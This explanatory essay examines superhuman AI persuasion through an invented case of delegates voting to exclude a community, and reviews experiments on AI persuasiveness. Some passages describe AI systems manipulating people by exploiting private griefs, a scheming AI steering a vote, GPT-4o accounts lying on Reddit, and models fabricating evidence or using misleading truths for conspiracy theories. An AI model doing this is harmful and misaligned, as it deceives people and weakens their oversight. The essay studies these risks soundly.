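# Superhuman AI Persuasion and Agreement That a Value System Is Intolerable

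## The situation and the two questions it raises

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's minds more than the best human persuaders can. An AI with that ability might bring almost everyone to agree on a moral question that had long divided them, such as whether some community's values are so abhorrent that the community should have no part in the future. A *disfavored value system* is a set of values, held by a real community, that someone is asking others to condemn. An *intolerability verdict* is a judgment that denies such a system any share of resources or influence over the future. A *persuaded consensus* is broad agreement that exists because one AI, or several similar ones, argued people into it. Anyone deciding whether to act on a persuaded consensus needs to know how much weight to give it, and the size of the majority does not settle that.

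### Why anyone would divide up the future

The question of how to divide the long-term future does not arise today, but it could with advanced AI, which could make decision-makers millions of times richer, bring resources far beyond Earth within reach, and make early decisions last for a very long time. The question matters only if people want different things from those resources. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that they will.

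The argument starts from what people agree on now. People with very different worldviews all favor health, wealth and autonomy, but largely because these help with almost any goal. For example, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that what matters is people getting what they want would both want diseases cured. But with vast resources, the first might build something like undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants left in it, which the second would regard as close to worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which people who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be nowhere near each other after 100 miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, but people would still start from different views and choose different ways of reflecting.

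That makes sharing look more promising than waiting for everyone to agree. Suppose most people want a comfortable, recognizably human utopia, and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each side could get nearly everything it wanted. *Stratified Utopia* sketches a more detailed division into shells around Earth, with ordinary values nearer the center and exotic ones further out. But someone has to decide who the parties to any such deal are.

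### Why some would leave a few value systems off the list

One reason is extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. If bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, using even a small fraction of the future's resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value, which makes any settlement with people whose values permit such threats dangerous.

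Fanaticism is another. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* finds that Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism share moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts such fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. More time to think might not cure it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that some people's values, even in idealized form, may be incompatible with an excellent future. *David Althaus's Shortform* gives a concrete reason: fanatics may believe it is good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", who could include everyone outside the ideology, and future technology could let them do it on an enormous scale.

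The same history can count against the people doing the excluding. In a comment on the fanaticism essay, a reader recalls the mass killings of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died and which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The commenter argues that confident, ostensibly rational worldviews whose holders see themselves as benevolent can also be dangerous. A campaign to exclude a community from the future would need a good deal of moral certainty and a group to treat as "them".

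Excluding people can also make the future less valuable, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate this loss with a toy model of an auction of space resources. Most bidders care mainly about the Milky Way, so distant galaxies sell cheaply to two rare types of people: "bodhisattvas", who are wholly committed to the correct values, and "rivals", who want the same galaxies for something incompatible. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future reaches B/(B + R) of its possible value. If each type makes up 1 in 10,000 people, a large population can expect about half of the possible value. A group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one bodhisattva, and if it expels that person, its future has zero value in the model.

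The model then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the total to zero. If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, admitting more people to power helps up to about 10,000 people and hurts after that. The essay calls that rate a wild guess and says a lone actor is unlikely to be able to do so much damage, so the figures deserve little trust. But the problem is real, because a rare value system might be the most valuable one present or the one that ruins everything. Strangeness is a poor guide to which it is, because *Convergence and Compromise* says the correct moral view, if there is one, would probably seem weird and even alien to most people.

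### The settlement case

The settlement case is an invented example. A thousand delegates meet to vote on whether one community, C, keeps its share of the future. C teaches its children that freely accepted suffering ennobles people. Before the delegates talk with an AI, 250 of them judge C intolerable. Afterwards 920 do, which leaves 80 who don't. So at least 670 of the 750 who had not judged C intolerable (89%) changed their minds, and more did if any of the original 250 switched the other way.

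C is a harder case than the fanatic or the destroyer. Its teaching doesn't call for hurting outsiders, and ascetics in several religions have believed something similar about their own lives. But C's children may be too young to accept anything freely, and there could be a vast number of them if C had whole star systems to settle. A thoughtful delegate could judge C either tolerable or intolerable.

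Two questions follow. Did the delegates change their minds for good reasons? And does their agreement give anyone the right to exclude C?

The answer to the first question depends partly on whether the AI's persuasion is superhuman in a weak or a strong sense. The weak sense means only that the AI won over more delegates than the best human advocate would have. AI has already reached roughly that level in some settings, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The strong sense means that the AI can bring most people to either side of a question, so it could have convinced the same delegates that C must keep its share.

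It also depends on what happened in the conversations. *Rational persuasion* is changing someone's mind by giving honest reasons that the person can weigh and reject. For example, the AI might show a delegate how people raised in C fare as adults, and the delegate is free to answer that the record isn't bad enough. *Manipulation*, as a working definition, is influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. An AI would plausibly be manipulating delegates if it learned which of them had lost a child and brought up dying children only with them, though philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

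*Moral deference* is accepting a moral claim because of who or what asserts it, without seeing the reasons for it. A delegate defers if they vote against C because the AI has been right about so much else, and couldn't reconstruct its argument an hour later. This may be sensible, and people defer to doctors all the time. But if 600 delegates did it, their votes would reflect the AI's opinion and very little of their own.

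The agreement can carry two kinds of weight. Its *evidential weight* is how much it should raise confidence that the agreed claim is true. In this case, that is how much more confident an outsider should be that C is intolerable after hearing that 920 delegates condemn it. Its *legitimating weight* is how much it adds to anyone's right to enforce what people agreed, which here is how much the 920 votes add to the right of the delegates, or anyone else, to take away C's share.

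### How the questions come apart

Suppose C's teaching wrecks the lives of most children who grow up with it, and the AI won the vote by exploiting each delegate's private griefs. The verdict is then true, but the delegates hold it for bad reasons. Showing that the AI manipulated them would mean that the vote was no reason to condemn C, but it would not show that C is tolerable. Someone should look at the children's lives directly.

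Now suppose the AI was scrupulously honest. It presented a survey of adults who grew up in C, named the survey's weaknesses, and invited objections. The delegates thought hard and were convinced. Years later, it turns out that the survey missed the people who were happiest there because they had moved to remote settlements. The AI used only rational persuasion, but the verdict was still false. The same thing can happen without a survey if the delegates and the AI all find some false moral premise obvious.

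So a verdict reached for good reasons may still be false, and even if it is true, those who reached it may have no right to act on it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. He objects to it in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" C's members could ask the delegates and the AI the same question.

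Not everyone separates the two so sharply. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can ground legitimate authority, but that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political questions. On that view too, the AI's record in other fields gives it little standing to rule on C unless someone can show that it is reliable about ethics in particular. The two kinds of weight can also separate in the opposite direction. If C had agreed beforehand to abide by the delegates' vote, the vote might bind it even though many delegates had reasoned badly, much as an election binds people who think the winning side was foolish. Theories of legitimacy differ on how far such a promise binds.

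### A friendly AI that is wrong

In the settlement case, a well-meaning AI could produce the same 920 votes as a scheming AI with its own reasons for wanting C gone, if it made an honest mistake about ethics and was very good at explaining its view. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a version of this possibility in which people solve, in a narrow sense, the problem of getting AI to do what its designers intend (alignment), but still lack the philosophical competence to cope with a persuasive AI's effect on their beliefs.

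A developer who wants an AI to reason better about ethics can have it write moral arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and train the AI toward the arguments that earn high grades. An unsound argument scores as well as a sound one if the graders find it equally convincing. In mathematics, a checker can tell the two apart, but most of moral philosophy has no equivalent. The procedure therefore rewards being convincing, and rewards being correct only as far as the graders can already recognize it. For this reason, Michael Dickens (2026), in *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, worries that training AI to do philosophy could make it better at persuading people of incorrect positions and make misaligned AI harder to catch.

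Dickens suggests using AI for the part of moral philosophy that people can check, namely formal proofs that start from reasonable-looking axioms and derive a conclusion many people dislike. Dickens had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attempt three such proofs, of which one was somewhat interesting and two were not. A more basic limit is that a proof can reveal an inconsistency without settling how to resolve it. If the delegates learn that they can't consistently hold, say, two principles about children's welfare and also tolerate C, they still have to decide whether to stop tolerating C or give up one of the principles.

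Some people expect the problem to shrink as AI improves. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps 60% odds that people could, in principle, create an AI that can work out the correct answers to the major questions of ethics, and thinks AIs would probably get closer to those answers than humans even if they fell short. The argument rests partly on an analogy with human evolution. Humans were never selected for philosophical insight, yet philosophers have worked out that some once-respectable theories are false, so a mind designed to do philosophy should do better.

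Bentham's Bulldog also describes ways of getting there. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the resulting AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The idea is that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. In another, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, developers build several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those rules on questions without them.

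Both proposals are serious, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to test. The first fails if graders at any stage start to mistake eloquence for insight, because later generations would inherit the error. The second fails if ethics depends on having the right starting intuitions, which success in physics or forecasting might not provide, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes. An AI could also be closer to the truth than humans on average and still be wrong about C. Even if there is a 60% chance that AI could someday find the right answers, the delegates have no way to tell whether the AI in front of them has found them.

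In the comments on Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai and Rohin Shah debated whether good intentions would be enough to keep AI from accidentally corrupting people's values. Shah was fairly hopeful, arguing that an AI that accepts correction would take care not to distort its overseers' values if they care about getting philosophy right and tell it so. Dai replied that competition pushes companies to build AIs that cater to their users, many of whom won't be so careful, and that a cautious AI's questions might themselves corrupt the person answering. One remedy Dai proposed was to understand philosophy well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That is also an unsolved philosophical problem, so an AI's claim to have solved it would need checking too.

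For C, a mistake of this kind could be permanent. *Convergence and Compromise* mentions ideas so potent that merely considering one makes a person likely to adopt it. Some of these ideas might also discourage any further change of mind. If the case against C were like that, the delegates might never reconsider it, and C would have lost the resources needed to argue back.

The first checks cover how far AI can persuade people at all, whether the same AI could have persuaded the delegates of the opposite view, and whether they heard an equally strong case for C. The next cover the means the AI used and what a delegate should do with an argument that he or she can neither refute nor verify. The last cover how much evidence the 920 votes provide, whether they give anyone a right to act, and what kind of process would produce an agreement that counts.

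## Measuring how far AI can move people

The first check is whether AI can shift opinion far enough to create a consensus that the reasons alone would not have produced. If it can shift opinion only slightly, a jump from 250 votes to 920 needs another explanation, such as strong evidence about C or the delegates' conversations with each other.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The most direct evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), the November revision of a paper they released in June. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and published their plans for all four before collecting data.

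In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI arguing for that stance, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Each effect below is the number of points by which a group's average final rating exceeded the control group's.

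| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters who competed against the AI had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the stances they expected to argue best, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. No individual did better than the AI's average either. The best debater's estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below that average.

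The coaching gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but they were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points in the experiment before the coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

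In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is larger than the 10.8 pence in the June version, the figure Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*.

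Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same stances again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. By then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

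### Why more information persuades

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI write about 55 words and take about 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

They think the extra words matter because of the information in them. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the different groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed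 the chat fell by only a little over half as much.

The account is incomplete. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the coached debaters must have made only about five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them, which suggests that each human claim was more persuasive. The set-up also slowed the humans down, because nobody could paste in text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done better.

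It also isn't clear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. The explanation matters for judging whether the delegates are responding to reasons, because a delegate moved by the number of claims rather than their content would be just as impressed by a long list of bad ones.

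In the experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who calls fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". His view is less reassuring given that participants seemed unable to tell which facts were true.

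People who know they are talking to an AI may resist even less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, apparently because they saw little chance of persuading it. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for the view they already hold, so those who just listened were easier to persuade. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The delegates know they are talking to an AI, so many might never try to put the case for tolerating C into words.

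### What makes an AI more persuasive, and less accurate

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025, corrected February 2026), examined what a developer could do to make an AI more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. For each conversation, the researchers told the model to use one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. They then used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

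A chat with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would move a person most, and sending that reply each time added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models.

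The most persuasive strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, including reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

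That last result doesn't settle the worry about an AI that exploits each delegate's private griefs, because the models had only people's opinions, their reasons for them, and basic demographic and political details. An AI told which delegates had lost a child would have much more to exploit.

Some of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, the fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The average setting had an effect of 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

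The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, warns in *How do AI models persuade?* against concluding that falsehoods persuade better than truths. It suggests that a model which has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable ones. One part of the experiment supports this caution: telling a model to use fabricated information led to more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what deliberate lying could achieve.

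Checking every claim wouldn't be enough to protect the delegates. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The AI could tell a delegate 37 true things about the unhappiest children in C and nothing about the other children there.

### Why the effects are hard to see outside the laboratory

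If AI is more persuasive than experts, political campaigns and intelligence agencies should be getting results with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for those results and found almost none. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 voters. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

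Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to give the AI their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Outside an experiment, most people never start the conversation. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, an even lower figure than the campaign's. The cost of reaching people also offsets much of what AI saves. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

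In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought, Linch (2026) calls the experimental set-ups "quite contrived" and points out that people deciding what to do with a fraction of a pound may behave differently when larger sums are at stake. Linch also defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, deceiving people and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional.

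The election evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the money went on ads, and the experiments found that one-way messages persuade less than conversations do. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Linch describes one case in which AI was persuasive outside a laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum, and the accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98% of human users. They did this partly by lying, and one account pretended to be a rape victim. However, people post on that forum to ask for arguments against their own views.

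So the sceptics are right that attention limits how far AI can move a whole population, but this gives little reassurance in the settlement case. The delegates have come to hear about C before voting, and they talk with the AI as part of the process. In that respect they are much more like the participants in the experiments than like voters who ignore a text message.

The delegates also differ from the participants in that they are deciding a community's future, and some will have held firm views about it for years. They may hear from friends and colleagues they trust, while the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows.

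### How much of the vote AI could explain

The evidence supports the weak form of superhuman persuasion in one kind of situation. When willing strangers discuss a policy by text, AI changes their minds more than the best human persuaders researchers have recruited do. Nobody has shown the same for speech, face-to-face meetings or high-stakes decisions. But the last of these experiments ended in May 2026, and later models may well be more persuasive.

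The strong form, in which an AI can bring most people to either side of a question, would require much larger effects. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose these rates applied to the settlement case, all 750 delegates who had not condemned C initially opposed the verdict, and none of the other 250 changed their minds. The AI would win over 360 delegates, for a total of 610 votes. The most successful group of humans would win over 255, for a total of 505. Reaching 920 votes would require winning over 89% of the 750.

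The total would also depend on when the vote took place. About 14% of the AI's average effect remained at the follow-up. If conversions faded at the same rate, about 50 of the 360 would still condemn C by then, and the verdict would have 300 votes. This calculation is crude, since an average shift in ratings doesn't convert directly into votes. But it suggests that a single round of conversations could produce an immediate majority that would be gone within a year.

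Even the most persuasive AI in the *Science* study falls short of the strong form. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that it would move people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. A delegate who started at 20 out of 100 would end up at about 46, still slightly on C's side. They also estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only about 3.2 points to the average effect, but found that better training methods could matter more than size.

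There is reason to expect AI's lead over humans to grow. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be far better than any human at finding such actions, so it might be substantially superhuman at persuasion even if it were always honest. For instance, an AI could truthfully tell each delegate how much they stood to gain from dividing up C's share. That might win their votes, but it would give them no reason to think C intolerable.

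Binder's argument also does not support the strong form. Honest persuasion of this kind works only when the evidence favors the action, so it would usually be harder to use for one side of a question than for the other. An AI that could win most delegates over to either side would need another ability, such as choosing true facts selectively or exploiting weaknesses in how people reason.

The experiments on expert persuaders can't show whether today's AI can argue well for any position. On each of their ten issues, the AI argued for only one stance, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue it well. An AI that does well in such a test might have done so only because it had the better case. Experiments on moral views come closer to answering this, because some of them set an AI to argue opposite sides of the same question.

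## Testing whether the AI could have argued people the other way

The *reversibility test* checks whether an AI that convinced people of one position would have convinced them equally well of the opposite. For example, someone could tell the AI that won over the delegates to argue that C should keep its share. If it convinces similar people just as easily, the delegates' agreement is very weak evidence about C.

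### How far a convincing argument should move someone

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the idea. Let I be the claim that C is intolerable, T the claim that it is tolerable, and E the event that a delegate talks with the AI and comes away convinced of I. A delegate's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 1. Writing P(E | I) for the probability of E if I is true, Bayes' rule gives the credences a delegate should have after E:

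P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E)

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E) and leaves

P(I | E) / P(T | E) = [P(I) / P(T)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | T)]

The new odds are the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the AI would convince the delegate if C is intolerable, divided by the probability that it would do so if C is tolerable.

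A delegate starts with a credence of 0.3 that C is intolerable, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the AI then convinces them that it is, those odds should be multiplied by the probability that the AI would convince them if C is intolerable, divided by the probability that it would if C is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.3. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, the odds rise to 0.64 and the credence to about 0.39. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the credence rises to about 0.79. The delegate may feel equally sure in all three cases, but that feeling is evidence that C is intolerable only if the AI was more likely to produce it when C is intolerable than when it is not.

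The AI's chance of convincing people of I when I is true can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by its chance of convincing them when I is false. An AI with superhuman persuasion in the strong form can bring most people to either side, so that second chance is more than half and the ratio is below 2. However good the AI's case is, it shouldn't raise a credence of 0.3 in I above about 0.46. A clumsy human advocate who convinces 20% of listeners when right and 2% when wrong gives a ratio of 10.

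Failing to be convinced can be more informative than being convinced. Suppose the AI has a 0.9 probability of persuading a delegate if C is intolerable and a 0.6 probability if C is tolerable. A delegate who starts with a 0.3 probability that C is intolerable, hears the AI out and still isn't persuaded should drop to about 0.10, since that outcome is four times as likely if C is tolerable. A likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence in C's favor and only returns the delegate to 0.3.

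### Measuring the ratio

Researchers can randomly assign similar people to hear the AI argue either that C is intolerable or that it isn't, ideally with further groups for comparison. One of these claims must be false, so if the AI convinces 80% of each group, it can convince 80% of people of a falsehood about C. Nobody can observe the delegates both in a world where C is intolerable and in one where it isn't, so turning this result into a likelihood ratio also requires assuming that the AI would be about as good at arguing for the false side whichever side that was.

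On questions with known answers, researchers can directly compare how well an AI persuades people of right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Most of them had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer.

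People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of about 2.4. So Claude was more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong, but agreement with it was weaker evidence that the answer was right. It was even slightly weaker evidence than the choice of someone who took the quiz alone. Those people were right 70.2% of the time and wrong 29.8%, a ratio of about 2.4.

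Disagreement with Claude was a better indicator of whether its answer was right than agreement was. People rejected its answer 54.3% of the time when it was wrong and 11.4% when it was right, a ratio of nearly 5. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the ratio for agreement was about 2.6 with the AI and 3.2 with humans on the same types of question. It was also lower with the AI in the first study.

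These questions covered trivia, optical illusions and forecasts, and today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers also have no answer key for whether C is intolerable, so on moral questions they can only measure how far the same AI moves people in each direction.

### Moving moral views in opposite directions

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of this kind in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, a deontological one that judged actions by whether they break moral rules and a utilitarian one that judged them by their overall consequences.

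In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the chatbot they had been randomly assigned and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Breaking a rule would do more good than harm in half of the dilemmas but not in the other half, where it was wrong on both deontological and utilitarian grounds. The researchers compared answers across the two halves to score each person's inclination toward each kind of reasoning separately.

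Each chatbot raised people's inclination toward its own moral theory and left their inclination toward the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. A gap of 0.9 means the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

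The groups had started out alike, so chance had in effect decided which moral outlook people moved toward, and their moving toward it was no evidence that it was right. But these were shifts in average scores, which don't show that either chatbot could have converted most people. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some of the lasting shift could come from remembering their earlier answers.

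The second study tested whether the effects spread to political views. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, restrictions on guns and the torture of terrorists. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which in turn reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The largest reduction, for abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot strengthened people's utilitarian inclination, but this had no detectable effect on their views of any policy.

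These effects are indirect. The researchers calculated them by combining the chatbot's effect on an inclination with the relationship between that inclination and people's views of a policy. This is weaker evidence than a plain difference between the groups' ratings.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted that only one of the two chatbots would move people's politics, because someone anxious not to do wrong tends to see voting for a new policy as risky and leaving things alone as safe. This general wariness of acting is a better explanation for the asymmetry than the idea that the more persuasive chatbot was right, which would mean that gun restrictions, abortion rights and torture are all mistakes.

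The same bias could distort a test in the settlement case. C already has a share, so taking it away is the new policy, and delegates wary of new policies would be easier to persuade in C's favor. If the chair instead asked whether to *grant* C a share, that wariness would work against C. Existing dislike of C would have a similar effect. Unequal results in the two directions therefore count as evidence only after someone has ruled out explanations like these.

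### A smaller study, and a statistical trap

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight fairly minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants discussed four of the wrongs for five minutes each with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating. For the other four, they chatted with a neutral chatbot about subjects like whether they preferred cats or dogs. After each chat, they rated the wrong again.

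The persuasive chatbot pushed down ratings above 5 and pushed up ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for wrongs it had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The analysis of the stricter direction included only 26 people, whose average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently.

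Using a person's first rating to decide which way the chatbot argues creates a problem called regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act 8 may be in a severe mood or have picked the wrong number, and their next rating will probably be closer to what they usually think. Since the chatbot always argued toward the middle, this drift would look just like persuasion.

The researchers checked for it by tracking acts that had similar first ratings but that participants had not discussed. Those ratings barely moved over the five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings among them had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The gap between the two had narrowed, which undercuts the researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks.

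The design is also limited as a test of reversibility because no chatbot pushed people who started out strict to be stricter. The study therefore shows that AI can move people from either end toward the middle, but not that it could move an undecided delegate to either end.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That may be right, but it isn't obvious what "convincing" means in a conversation about cats and dogs. It would have been a better test to ask participants directly whether they thought the chatbot was meant to change their minds.

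### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

The largest of these experiments concerns facts rather than values. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against.

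Newer models with their normal safeguards moved people further. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. The researchers had told these models they could make up evidence, and more than 80% of the claims that two of them made in support of the theories were false.

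Truth did help in some ways. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If all the theories were false, a shift that large was about 2.3 times as likely when the AI was arguing for the truth, so it was better evidence that the AI was right than a modest shift was. When the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to support. When it did stick to its task, it kept 64% of its usual effect by choosing true but misleading claims.

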